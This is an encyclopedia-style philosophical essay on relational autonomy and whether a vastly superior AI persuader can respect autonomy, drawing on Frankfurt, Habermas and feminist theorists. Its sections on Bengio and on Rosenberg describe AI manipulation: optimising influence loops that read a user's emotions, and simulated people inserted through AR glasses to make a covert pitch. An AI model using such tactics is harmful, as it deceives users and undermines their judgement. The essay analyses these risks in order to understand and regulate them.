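# Relational autonomy and the claim that a far superior persuader cannot respect autonomy

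## Autonomy, persuasion and the claim that a far superior persuader must abstain

Autonomy is self-government. As Natalie Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a person is autonomous when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. Theories of relational autonomy hold that autonomy belongs to socially formed persons and depends on their relationships. Some people argue that a persuader who vastly outmatches its audience, as a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) might, leaves that audience no autonomy. Their conclusion, the abstention claim, is that such a persuader must not persuade at all, even for the audience's good. Relational theorists reply that other people's influence forms every self, so influence alone cannot destroy autonomy.

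### Autonomy as self-government

Philosophers use "autonomy" in several related senses. Kant used "moral autonomy" to mean the capacity to give oneself the moral law. A region's people claim political autonomy when they reject the authority of outsiders. Personal autonomy, the narrower sense that matters for persuasion, is a person's capacity to decide for herself how to live, which she can exercise even when she chooses badly or wrongly.

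Autonomy is hard to define because nobody acts free of influence. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), ask what separates the influences that undermine a person's autonomy from those that merely play a part in her governing herself. Philosophers agree that the standard examples, brainwashing and addiction, threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why.

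Most accounts of autonomy since the 1970s have been procedural, which means that whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person formed it or reflected on it, not on its content. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began this line of work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, they wanted to know which decisions deserve protection from paternalism, the overriding of a person's choice for her own good. A decision rooted in someone's values deserves that protection, but one she makes from weakness of will, against her own better judgement, may not.

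In Frankfurt's account, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or resign from a job. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act. Roughly, a person acts autonomously when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to be moved by. Course notes from Pomona College cite Frankfurt's 1971 example of an unwilling addict, whose will is not free because it is not the will he wants to have. An addict who does not object to his addiction meets the condition for autonomy.

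For Frankfurt, it did not matter where the endorsement came from. Values that a person picked up from her parents or church can therefore be her own, but a standard objection is that values implanted by a hypnotist can be too. The account also faces a regress. If a second-order volition makes a desire one's own, something must make that volition one's own, and a third-order volition only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt first replied that the series can end in a "decisive commitment", which a person makes without reservation. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This is a problem in cases of persuasion, because a good enough persuader would leave its listener satisfied.

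Dworkin put more weight on reflection. He took autonomy to include the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires, and to override those one does not identify with. He also required "procedural independence", which means that nothing may subvert the reflection. Andrews Reath, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), lists the usual obstructions as psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, and adds that anyone who takes this approach must still spell out the conditions. The list does not include honest argument, however skilled the arguer. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's view "structural" and Dworkin's "procedural", but in the wider and more common usage both are procedural, because neither restricts what an autonomous person may want.

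### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion is influence by reasons, evidence and argument that the other person can assess. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with an AI fitness assistant, which persuades rationally if it explains how exercise benefits the heart, but manipulates if it exploits a user's worries about her body, or withholds the risks of overtraining, to keep her using the product. Deception is influence by inducing a false belief, and many writers class it as a kind of manipulation. Coercion is influence that leaves a person no acceptable alternative, typically through a threat.

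El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for both manipulation and rational persuasion, while other writers use it only for the rational kind. The difference matters here because almost everyone already objects to manipulation, deception and coercion, at least as a rule. The abstention claim is radical because it extends to rational persuasion, which ethicists have usually regarded as the respectful way to change a mind. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's summary of the standard view, that rational persuasion "is always permissible" because it appeals to people's capacity for reason, and they link it to Jürgen Habermas's ideal of deliberation in which only the better argument has force. They add that rational persuasion can still lead to harm. For example,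 someone can argue a parent into serving a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is less clear than the definitions suggest. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, take one test from Daniel Susser and his co-authors. Someone who has been rationally persuaded understands how and why her beliefs changed, and endorses the new ones, whereas a manipulated person cannot make sense of her own motives when she reflects on her decision. But Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line, and give the example of using facts selectively to support a case. There is also no agreed theory of manipulation to settle the matter. *Interpersonal Manipulation* reports that counterexamples have severely undermined accounts of manipulation as hidden influence,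 as the subversion of autonomy and as the bypassing of rationality, and it also criticises the influential rival view that manipulation is trickery.

### Mara's decision and four asymmetries

Suppose Mara is deciding whether to leave a secure job. If nobody advises her, there is a 0.40 chance that she leaves. A friend can move that chance to anywhere between 0.35 and 0.50, depending on what they choose to tell her. A far superior persuader, using only true statements, can move it to anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90.

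Suppose each adviser wants a particular outcome and pushes for it as hard as possible. A friend who wants Mara to leave has a 0.50 chance of succeeding, and a friend who wants her to stay has a 0.65 chance. The superior persuader has a 0.90 chance whichever outcome it wants. Everything it tells her is true, so lying explains none of its success, but much of that success might come from selecting which facts to tell her. It can tell her how many people regret staying too long in a safe job if it wants her to leave, or how many new ventures fail if it wants her to stay, and both figures can be correct.

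Some philosophers also have doubts about even honest argument when the choice is one of career. Gabriel and colleagues discuss transformative choices, in which a person learns what an option is like only by taking it, and taking it changes what she values. They cite Farbod Akhlaghi's argument that someone who reasons with a person about such a choice may respect her as a competent thinker and still intrude on her "revelatory autonomy", her right to find out who she will become by choosing for herself. This objection doesn't depend on asymmetry, so it would apply to Mara's friend too.

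An asymmetry of influence is a large gap between two parties in their ability to predict and change each other's beliefs and choices. Several advantages can produce this gap, and a persuader may have only some of them.

A superior persuader's most obvious advantage is knowledge of the listener. Jones and Bergen observe that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, can ask users questions, store the answers and fit each message to a person's writing style or apparent state of mind. Mara's persuader might learn that she is moved by stories but not by statistics. It is unclear how much this helps, since Jones and Bergen also cite studies in which tailoring gave political messages only a limited advantage.

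Skill in argument is a separate matter. A persuader could know nothing about Mara and still have a better case, and a better reply to every objection, than anyone she has met. Language models have taken in far more facts, points of view and advice on how to persuade than one person could read, and developers could also train them directly on whether they change readers' minds. (Experimenters have begun to measure how persuasive the results are.)

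A chatbot also has more time and attention than Mara's friend, who has a job and gets tired of the subject. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and work over long periods, in steps small enough to escape notice. It doesn't face the embarrassment or damage to reputation that makes a human advocate give up.

Unlike knowledge, skill and time, reach (the number of people a persuader can address at once) doesn't change Mara's own odds, but it does change the total number of people who leave. Of 1,000 people in her position, about 400 would leave if nobody advised them, and a single persuader talking to all of them could lower the expected number to 100 or raise it to 900. Reach may also remove a safeguard, because the friend Mara would ask for a second opinion may have been talking to the same persuader.

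### The argument for abstention

The case for the abstention claim has three premises.

1. A choice is autonomous only if it comes from the person who makes it and not from another's influence.
2. A far superior persuader's influence settles the choice of the person it addresses.
3. Anyone who respects another's autonomy must not settle that person's choice.

So a far superior persuader must abstain from persuading.

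Much depends on what "settles" and "comes from" mean. In premise 2, "settles" has to mean something like "makes Mara's choice depend mostly on what the persuader wants", because she still has a one in ten chance of disappointing her persuader and so the outcome isn't certain. On that reading premise 2 is plausible at 0.90 and implausible for the friend, and its defenders need to say where the line between them falls. "Comes from" in premise 1 is a bigger problem. If it means that a person must be the ultimate source of her own values, then nobody is autonomous, as Reath warns about any such demand. If it means only that she can assess her values critically and act on those she endorses, Mara may well meet the condition. On Frankfurt's account she meets it whether the persuader talks her into leaving or into staying, provided that she endorses the desire she ends up acting on. Defenders of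 abstention will take that as a reason to distrust Frankfurt's account, and his followers will take it as a reason to distrust premise 1.

Premise 3 rests on a familiar view of respect for persons. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* describes it as respect for the exercise of their capacity for autonomy, and derives from it duties to refrain from coercion, manipulation and paternalistic interference. So if it is wrong to settle Mara's choice, the persuader is not excused by doing so in her interest. But the same source also derives positive duties to support autonomy, so a persuader who knows something Mara needs for her decision, and keeps silent out of respect, may be failing her.

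The prohibition follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 explains why settling someone's choice would violate her autonomy, but if that premise is false, a defender of the argument could look for another explanation. Refuting premise 1 is therefore not enough to show that the superior persuader may speak.

### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers developed relational theories in opposition to a picture of the autonomous person as self-sufficient and untouched by social ties. Stoljar divides the theories into causal and constitutive ones. On a causally relational account, relationships help or hinder the development of autonomy but are not part of its definition. Jennifer Nedelsky holds that people become able to be autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones, rather than through isolation, and Marilyn Friedman adds that a lack of suitable relationships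 can stunt the capacity. Once someone has the capacity, though, she can in principle exercise it in bad surroundings. On a constitutively relational account, some social or interpersonal condition is part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana argues that a slave is not autonomous, however clearly he thinks, because he lacks power over the direction of his life. Procedural theories are usually causal, with exceptions such as Westlund's. In Mara's case, a causal theorist would ask whether her upbringing and friendships have left her able to weigh what the persuader tells her, and whether the persuader is now strengthening or weakening that ability. A constitutive theorist may also have to ask how she and the persuader stand in relation to each other.

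All these theorists have reason to reject premise 1 in its strict form, since it would deny autonomy to anyone raised by other people. They disagree about what should replace it. Those who think the danger lies in power can drop premise 1 and still require Mara's persuader to stay silent if it could interfere in her life at will. Those who emphasise self-trust, or a person's readiness to answer for her reasons, also have reason to dispute premise 2, because a large shift in the odds does not settle Mara's choice if she still trusts her own judgement and can defend or revise her reasons when challenged. Defenders of abstention can try to save premise 1 by limiting it to deliberate steering, which would exclude most of the influence of parents and cultures but still cover a persuader aiming for a particular outcome. Experiments bear on premise 2 because they can partly measure how far an AI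 can move people and whether those people can still judge what it tells them. If a relationship with an AI could support a person's autonomy, premise 3 would need to be paired with a duty to help Mara decide, which silence might breach.

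## The case that a great enough asymmetry removes autonomy

The argument for abstention depends most on premise 2, the claim that a far superior persuader settles the choice of the person it addresses. The best support for that premise comes from writers who do not conclude that such a persuader must stay silent. Habermas (2003; German original 2001), in *The Future of Human Nature*, argued that one person's design can bind another, but his subject was genetic engineering. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare a superhuman persuader to an adult who talks a child into something. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists the advantages of conversational AI, several of which he thinks have no human equivalent. The last two works recommend restrictions on AI that fall well short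 of silence.

### Prediction and control

The simplest argument for premise 2 is about prediction. Suppose a persuader knows how a person would respond to every message it could send her. When it picks a message, it also chooses what she will do, even if every message is true. If she would react differently to the same figures on a slide and in plain text, the persuader also chooses her reaction when it chooses the format, and no format is neutral.

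Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation, and a persuader has three true things to tell her. She would agree if she heard the survival rate or heard about a former patient who is glad he had the operation, but refuse if she heard the complication rate. A persuader who knows this can get either answer by choosing which to tell her, and she will have a genuine reason for the answer she gives.

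Control takes more than prediction, though. Another patient might agree to the operation whatever anyone told her, in which case the persuader could foresee her decision perfectly and have no influence over it. It also needs a set of messages to which she would respond differently. (Mara's persuader has a large set, which is why it can move her so far.)

Taken at face value, the argument applies to silence as well as speech, because the persuader can also foresee the result of saying nothing. If the first patient would refuse the operation when told nothing, a persuader that stays silent has chosen refusal just as much as one that quotes the complication rate. Defenders can reply that making someone choose is worse than letting her choose, much as many people think that killing is worse than letting die. That view is respectable, but it is an extra premise that does not follow from the persuader's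 ability to predict. In online discussion of AI, the argument has appeared with a different conclusion, that an accurate predictor cannot avoid manipulating people. If that is true, a duty to avoid manipulation makes little sense.

The argument also seems to imply that close friends manipulate each other. A man's oldest friend may know that the man will ignore statistics but will see a doctor if reminded of his father's heart attack. So the friend mentions the heart attack. The friend foresaw the response and chose his words to get it, yet most people would say that he knows how to talk to the man.

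Defenders could accept this and say that the friend is manipulating him. But then much of ordinary friendship counts as manipulation, and calling something manipulation no longer gives a reason to silence anybody. Or they could say that a friend's foresight is patchy and his influence small. That is true, but they would still have to say how much foresight is too much. A better answer is that friends can predict each other. The man knows that his friend frets about health and can allow for it, whereas the patient cannot allow for the leanings of a persuader she cannot read. On this version, the problem is the gap between the two parties, and foresight is only one way of producing that gap.

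Even a large asymmetry between persuader and listener can be harmless. A pharmacist who tells a customer that two of his medicines are dangerous together can be almost certain that he will stop combining them, because he is sensible. If she would have warned him regardless of how she expected him to respond, she predicted his choice but did not make it for him. The argument from prediction therefore works only against a persuader that selects its messages for the outcome they will produce, and the argument's defenders still have to show that such steering differs from ordinary influence.

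### Habermas on being designed by someone else

Habermas was responding to "liberal eugenics", the proposal that parents should be free to choose their children's genes. He accepted genetic treatment that prevents serious disease, because a doctor can presume that the future person would consent to it. He objected to enhancement, such as selecting genes for mathematical or musical talent.

Habermas thinks that a newborn becomes a person by entering a community of speakers and that people become distinct individuals through socialisation, so his argument does not start from a self-sufficient individual. He holds that a self stays stable only within relationships of mutual recognition, which is also why other people can damage it. A relational theorist could accept nearly all of this. So Habermas cannot be objecting to the mere fact that parents form their children, and a defender of abstention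 who borrows from him does not need premise 1 in its strict form.

Habermas is concerned with how parents shape a child. They bring her up largely by talking to her, and even when she is too young to follow their reasons, they have reasons that she can question later. As an adolescent she can argue with them, reject what they wanted for her and come to a different understanding of her childhood, and so make up for the earlier asymmetry between them. Parents who select her genes also have expectations of her, but Habermas calls the genetic programme "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". She can interpret the intention behind it but cannot argue with it or undo it.

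He thinks this could harm her in two ways. She may stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else helped shape it from the start. She may also stop seeing herself as her designer's equal, because the two can never change places. A child's social dependence on her parents ends as she grows up, but a designed person's dependence on her designer does not. The designer has altered the starting conditions of her identity "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable manner".

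Habermas treats the harm as possible rather than certain. A daughter whose parents chose genes to make her musical may love music and feel no alienation. But nobody can be sure in advance that her wishes will match theirs, and if they clash she has no remedy. In his view, the damage comes from her knowing that another person intended her to have those genes, and he denies that his argument relies on genes fixing the course of a life.

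The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Habermas quotes, had similarly worried that genetic technology would turn later generations into "the defenseless objects of prior choices made by the planners of today". Habermas found this too abstract, since in a liberal society millions of parents with different preferences would make the choices, not a state with a single plan. An AI that advised millions of people towards the same ends would be closer to what Jonas feared.

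Habermas also draws on Hannah Arendt's idea of "natality", the new beginning that comes with every birth, which she connected with people's ability to start something new by acting. He adds that someone who was purely a product of her upbringing would have no standpoint from which to call her life her own. Her body gives her one, because its origins precede her upbringing and nobody chose them. If her parents had chosen them, that standpoint would be less secure. He concedes that Arendt's description does not by itself show that a designed person would lose this standpoint. Bennett (2021) argues that liberal critics have overlooked how far Habermas's idea of natality differs from Arendt's.

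The usual objection is that parents have always shaped their children, sometimes permanently. Habermas considers a child whose parents drill her in tennis or the violin before she is old enough to accept or refuse, and who grows up wanting an entirely different life. He grants that such training is on a par with genetic programming if its effects really are irreversible and set the course of her life. But he takes this as a criticism of the drilling, and denies that one questionable practice can excuse another. This concession matters for persuasion because it means that the wrong does not depend on genes. A purely social influence could be objectionable for the same reason, provided that its effects are irreversible and the person had no chance to answer it.

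### Pugh's replies and later readings

Some bioethicists have been scornful of Habermas's arguments. Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, thinks Habermas deserves a better reply and offers several, though he considers none decisive. Against the argument from natality, he points out that a mother's diet affects her child before birth, as may the music she plays, and that nobody thinks these influences prevent the child from seeing herself as the author of her life. He also finds a tension in the exception for medical treatment. Correcting a disease in an embryo removes chance from its genes just as an enhancement would. Treatment isn't neutral about values either, since some deaf parents do not regard deafness as an affliction.

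Pugh also suggests that Habermas portrays people as too passive, since they interpret the influences on them and define who they are once they can critically evaluate their values and desires. Of his replies, this one would matter most for persuasion, but it is also the hardest to maintain when the persuader is far superior, because such a persuader could influence that evaluation too.

The other replies concern the pressure of parents' expectations. Pugh considers the proposal that parents should enhance only general-purpose traits, such as a good memory, which are useful in nearly any life and so don't commit a child to a particular one. A comparable persuader would teach the patient to read medical statistics and let her decide whether to have the operation. Habermas had already objected to the memory example, because being unable to forget can be a curse. Pugh answers that parents can't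 be certain of the effects of bedtime stories either, and that they can reasonably act on what will probably help. He adds that the child could respond to her parents' choice if future technology made enhancements reversible, as it might. But he admits that she would probably have to wait years before anyone treated her consent as valid, and that she might not dare to tell parents who had paid a great deal for her talents that she wanted them reversed.

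More recent critics accuse Habermas of exaggerating what genes do. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, says the charge comes from reading him as making an empirical claim about the effects of gene editing. She reads him as asking how people want to understand themselves, a question whose answer does not depend on how strongly genes shape character, though she admits that some of his wording invites the empirical reading. Hockings (2024), in *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, finds the argument from autonomy promising, but only if it concentrates on how new technologies could change the way socialisation turns people into individuals. He recommends a precautionary approach. Hockings is writing about genetics, but the same question would arise if children learned to think partly by talking to AI.

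### Answering a superior persuader

Habermas did not apply his argument to AI persuasion himself, and doing so is difficult because people can answer back in a conversation. The patient can ask her persuader for its reasons, tell it that it is wrong, consult somebody else or stop talking to it, while a designed child can do none of these things with her genome. By Habermas's own test, an honest conversation is the model of acceptable influence as long as each person remains free to say yes or no, however clever the other speaker is. The argument from natality is even harder to apply, since nobody can persuade a person before she is born.

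Defenders of abstention can question whether a far superior persuader really answers a patient's objections. Suppose it has foreseen each one and prepared a reply that will satisfy her. She can say no at any moment, but the persuader has correctly predicted that she won't, and nothing she says will change the decision it is trying to get her to make. Habermas distinguishes a strategist, who anticipates other people's decisions in the light of his own preferences, from a person engaged in "communicative action", who wants to reach an understanding with someone. A persuader that treats every objection as something to overcome is a strategist in this sense, even if all its arguments are good.

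This distinction has little to do with ability, which is a problem for the case for abstention. A mediocre salesman who would never change his mind fails the test, while a vastly superior persuader passes if it would drop its recommendation on hearing a good objection. Such a persuader therefore has no reason to keep quiet.

Persuasion looks more like genetic design when it begins early. A child who talks every day from the age of four to an AI with a plan for her is in much the same position as the drilled violinist. She is too young to accept or refuse the plan, and may be unable to undo its effects when she is older. Adults can also make irreversible decisions under a persuader's influence, and the operation may be one of them. But the irreversibility there comes from the decision itself, and an ordinary friend could have persuaded someone to make it.

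Habermas's point about changing places may be more useful to the abstention claim. He holds that no dependence on another person should be irreversible, and parents' advantage over their children is tolerable partly because it passes. A superior AI's advantage over people would not pass. If the patient relies on it for every important decision, she will never be able to advise it in return, and after some years she may find it hard to manage without it. This is a serious reason to limit long-term dependence on such a system, but a poor reason for the system to stay silent, because it would apply equally to a system she relied on only for calculations and would not rule out a single conversation about the operation.

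### The adult and the child

AI researchers led by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal acknowledge that superhuman persuasion may be hard to imagine, and suggest thinking of an intelligent adult who convinces a child to act against the child's own interests. The adult may know more, reason better, be more skilled at psychological manipulation and be willing to ignore ethical boundaries. People have some defences against manipulation by other people, but a superintelligent system might discover methods nobody is prepared for, just as AI systems beat the best Go players with strategies those players had not envisioned. The researchers are concerned about a rogue AI that needs people to do things for it in the physical world. In a strongly hierarchical government or company, it might only have to persuade the leaders.

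The comparison makes premise 2 easier to believe, since a small child often has little chance of weighing what a determined adult tells her. It gives less support to abstention. Adults use the same advantages to get children to wear seat belts and learn to read, and a parent who never persuaded a child of anything, out of respect for her autonomy, would be neglecting her. The adult in the comparison acts wrongly because he works against the child's interests and is prepared to manipulate her.

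Defenders have a good answer to this. Adults may steer children because children cannot yet govern themselves and somebody has to decide for them. Adults can already govern themselves, so a superior AI that steered them as they steer children would be acting paternalistically.

But this assumes that a gap in ability takes away the weaker party's capacity to judge, which the comparison with a child does not establish. A small child's judgement is poor whoever she is talking to, because she doesn't understand money or death or what next year will be like. An adult talking to a far cleverer being still understands everything she understood before. That understanding would not help her in chess, where only relative skill counts and a decent player loses to a grandmaster. It would help her in a lecture, where how much she can assess depends mainly on her own knowledge and on how clearly the lecturer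 explains things. Premise 2 holds only if persuasion is more like chess. An honest persuader that wanted her to understand could make it more like a lecture, while one that only wanted her agreement would have no reason to.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would explain observations and estimate how likely its answers are to be true. Users could question it about the justification for each of its claims. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. This matters for the argument from prediction, because a system that ignores the effects of its answers cannot select an answer for its effects. The researchers also suggest using another instance of the system as a guardrail, which would withhold a prediction if releasing it would influence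 the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, for instance by swaying an election. The guardrail would withhold answers only in particular cases, and the rest of the time people would get explanations from a system that might know far more than they do.

### Rosenberg's asymmetries

Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, describes seven asymmetries between a user and an AI agent that talks to her through augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated sights and sounds to her surroundings. Those in knowledge, argument and tactics resemble the advantages of Mara's persuader, though Rosenberg adds that the agent could produce facts faster than anyone can check them. The user knows nothing about the agent, whose apparent age and background are invented. The agent can read her emotions from her face and voice, but its own expressions are fabricated. The company behind it can learn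 over time which tactics work on her, even if she believes she is meeting a different character each time. She may also defer to the agent just because she believes it is cleverer than she is.

His claim that several of these advantages have no human equivalent seems too strong. A con man also invents a background and fakes his feelings while studying his victim's, and a debater can cite more facts than anyone has time to check. The best candidate for an advantage without a human equivalent is the agent's ability to remember a person across its many disguises. Someone who escapes one pushy salesman can usually start afresh with the next, although a firm whose staff share notes on customers comes close to what Rosenberg describes. Much of his list is a forecast, and he does not test whether the advantages together amount to control over anyone's choices.

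Rosenberg's "AI Manipulation Problem" supports premise 2 more strongly. In it, an agent tries to influence a user, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats these steps until it achieves its objective. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which keeps a house at the right temperature by measuring and correcting. The loop removes a weakness in the argument from prediction, because the persuader can start with a poor guess and improve on it, without knowing in advance how a person would respond to every message.

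In one of his examples, a man wearing AI glasses in a coffeehouse overhears a couple talking about how happy they are with their new car. The couple are a simulation that the glasses added while he was looking away. The system monitors his gaze, pupils and breathing, and when his attention rises at the mention of the engine, it moves their conversation on to performance. He is taking part in a sales pitch without knowing it, through reactions he doesn't control. This is much closer to Habermas's genome case than an ordinary conversation is, because the man cannot contest an intention he doesn't know about. But it is also deception, which almost everyone already condemns. If he knew that the couple were an advertisement, he could discount what they said or take off the glasses.

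Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact. He would also limit the tracking of behaviour and emotions, require promotional agents to look different from real people and name their sponsors, and forbid agents from borrowing features of a user's face, a tactic that increases trust. He would still allow agents to persuade. He says using them to sell customers more than they intended to buy is not a threat to society, and he sees possible benefits in tutors and assistants that build rapport by mirroring a user's manner. These rules would not satisfy a defender of the abstention claim, because a persuader could follow all of them and still be far better informed, and far better at arguing, than anyone it spoke to.

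## The reply that no self exists before social influence

Relational theorists aim their main reply at premise 1, which requires an autonomous choice to come from the person herself and not from another's influence. They argue that everyone learned to speak, reason and care about things from other people.

### The self-sufficient individual

Feminist philosophers developed this point as a criticism of political theory. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined men springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to one another. As Keller (1997) recounts, Seyla Benhabib used the mushrooms to illustrate the "disembedded and disembodied" self that she found in the social contract tradition from Hobbes to John Rawls. The complaint is about Hobbes's method, since he did not think that people really grow this way. A theorist who starts from adults without parents will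 tend to treat every relationship as one those adults chose to enter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999) extends the complaint to the Kantian moral agent, who uses reason to rise above custom and personal preference, and to "homo economicus", who ranks his desires and works out how to satisfy them. In both pictures of the self, according to the entry, "no one seems to be born and raised". They leave out the people who fed and taught the future reasoner. Most of those people were women, so the omission also hides women's work and makes independence look like a man's own achievement.

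Wilder, discussing the philosopher Lorraine Code, compares this kind of self to a citadel under constant attack, mostly from contact with other people. A person needs other people to develop a mind of her own in the first place. If she thinks of herself as a citadel, though, she will find the abstention claim natural, because a more capable attacker is always more dangerous.

Annette Baier argued in 1985 that people are "second persons", meaning that they learn how to be persons from those they depend on as children. Stoljar's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes her line that "persons are essentially successors, heirs to other persons who formed and cared for them". An heir did nothing to produce her fortune, but it belongs to her, and she may spend it in ways that the person who left it to her would have strongly disapproved of. Values could come from other people and belong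 to a person in the same way.

Nedelsky (1989), in *Reconceiving Autonomy*, argued that feminists should keep the value of autonomy and discard the individualism that liberal theory had attached to it. She held that relationships make people able to govern themselves. If so, nobody could protect a child's autonomy by keeping other people away from her. Nedelsky went further in *Law's Relations* (2011), which Friedman discusses in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), describing relations as "not just potential threats to autonomy but its source" and rejecting independence as a myth. At one point she described independence as the capacity to make decisions without being subject to anyone else's preferences, judgements or choices, which is close to what premise 1 demands.

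Friedman thinks that Nedelsky exaggerates what her opponents believe. She says that no major philosophical account requires an autonomous person to oppose the norms of her community, and most accept that a person's outlook can have social origins. She also points out that Nedelsky's own description of autonomy as finding "one's own law" sounds individualistic. Friedman sees nothing wrong with that, because a law can be a person's own even if her relationships explain how she came to have it. For example, a woman can use the critical habits she learned from her parents to challenge their religion. Friedman adds that members of subordinated groups may have good reason to want independence, and that they can want it without believing that they made themselves.

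Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, observes that most recent theories of autonomy accept that social relationships form people's identities, so calling a theory "relational" in this broad sense no longer does much to distinguish it from others. Few philosophers, therefore, defend the strict version of premise 1.

### The argument from social formation

The relational argument against premise 1 has four steps.

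1. Other people form every self.
2. Some selves are autonomous.
3. So formation by other people is compatible with autonomy.
4. So a ban on influence as such has no basis in respect for autonomy.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Step 1 is very hard to deny, since even a hermit thinks in a language that other people taught him. Step 2 is easier to deny, and Baumann reports that some feminist and communitarian critics denied it. They concluded that social beings cannot achieve autonomy and are no worse off without it. But their conclusion doesn't support the abstention claim, because if nobody is autonomous, a persuader has no autonomy to take away.

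The move to step 4 is more open to challenge, because steps 1 to 3 are about selves and premise 1 is about choices. A defender of abstention might agree that parents and teachers form a child's self, but insist that once she has grown up her choices must come from that self without further interference. On this view, Mara's persuader has arrived too late to help form her self and would only be interfering with her choices.

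Relational theorists can answer that other people keep shaping the self throughout adulthood. Adults change when they fall in love, lose an argument or work for someone they admire. A value that someone absorbed slowly at five may feel more like her own than one she picked up suddenly at thirty, but both came from other people. *The Social Nature of Autonomy* argues that people need others to exercise their autonomy as well as to develop it, and that becoming self-sufficient would mean abandoning autonomy. Mara, for example, could hardly think about leaving her job without relying on what others have told her about the new work's pay and how it suited people who tried it.

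Relational theorists who deny that autonomy is freedom from influence need to say what it is. Linda Barclay, in an essay on autonomy and the social self (2000), located it in how a person responds to influence. In her view, social forces shape everyone, but an autonomous person reflects on those forces and takes part in deciding what her life will be, while someone who lacks autonomy passively absorbs them. Suppose Mara and her brother both grew up hearing that sensible people keep steady jobs. He has never thought about it, but she has asked herself why their parents believed it, remembered that their father was once out of work for two years, and considered whether she should share his fear. On Barclay's view, her brother doesn't govern himself in this matter but Mara does, even if she decides that their parents were right.

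### Endorsement, skills and history

Friedman, Diana Meyers and John Christman each offer a test of whether someone has responded to influence in the right way. All three accounts are causally relational.

For Friedman, a person is autonomous when she acts on wants that she has endorsed on reflection. Her reflection may end in wholehearted commitment, half-hearted commitment or rejection. It need not be conscious or careful, and it can involve emotion and imagination. She can be autonomous whatever she endorses. Friedman considers a woman who stays in an abusive relationship because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. Coercive conditions make her choice a less reliable guide to what she really cares about, but Friedman counts it as autonomous if these beliefs are what she really cares about. On this account, autonomy comes in degrees. The woman's choice passes the threshold,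 but she is less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

In Mara's case, Friedman's test depends on what she cares about. Suppose that, on reflection, she cares far more about supporting her children than about anything the new career offers, and supporting them requires her to stay. If the persuader gets her to leave without changing what she cares about, she acts against her own commitments and does not leave autonomously. But suppose she cares about security and adventure about equally. The persuader might then be able to persuade her either way, and either decision could express something she has endorsed. So on Friedman's account, a rise in her chance of leaving from 0.40 to 0.90 does not show that she has lost her autonomy. If the persuader also taught her to trust its judgement over her own, and she endorsed that habit, she might still pass the threshold,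 though with less autonomy than before.

Meyers treats autonomy as a competency made up of skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. Roughly, these are the abilities to find out what one feels and values, to decide what sort of person to be, and to act accordingly. She thinks the authentic self develops as people use these skills, rather than existing beforehand as a hidden core. Upbringing can train the skills unevenly. Meyers thinks girls in Western cultures learn an emotional receptivity that helps with self-discovery but may hinder self-definition and self-direction, and that the reverse is likely for boys. She also distinguishes autonomy in particular situations from "programmatic" autonomy, which covers major questions such as whether to have children or devote oneself to a career. A woman may manage everyday decisions very well even though her upbringing left her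 with a narrow view of the lives open to her.

Mara faces a programmatic question. If the persuader only tells her the failure rate for new ventures, she will get little practice in any of these skills. If it asks what she dislikes about her present job and gets her to imagine the new one in detail, including the bad weeks, she may be better at making her next big decision too. Either conversation might leave her with a 0.90 chance of staying, but on Meyers's account they differ in their effect on her skills.

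Meyers gives education programmes about female genital cutting as real examples of influence that builds these skills. One programme invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another encouraged them to empathise with women who had suffered infections and with the families of those who had died. In a third, women imagined the lives of women who shared their religion but came from other cultures. Meyers thinks programmes like these increase women's autonomy. They challenge premise 1 more than an ordinary childhood does because they influenced adults deliberately. The organisers presumably also hoped that fewer women would choose the practice. If so, the example would still count against premise 1 even if the premise were limited to deliberate steering.

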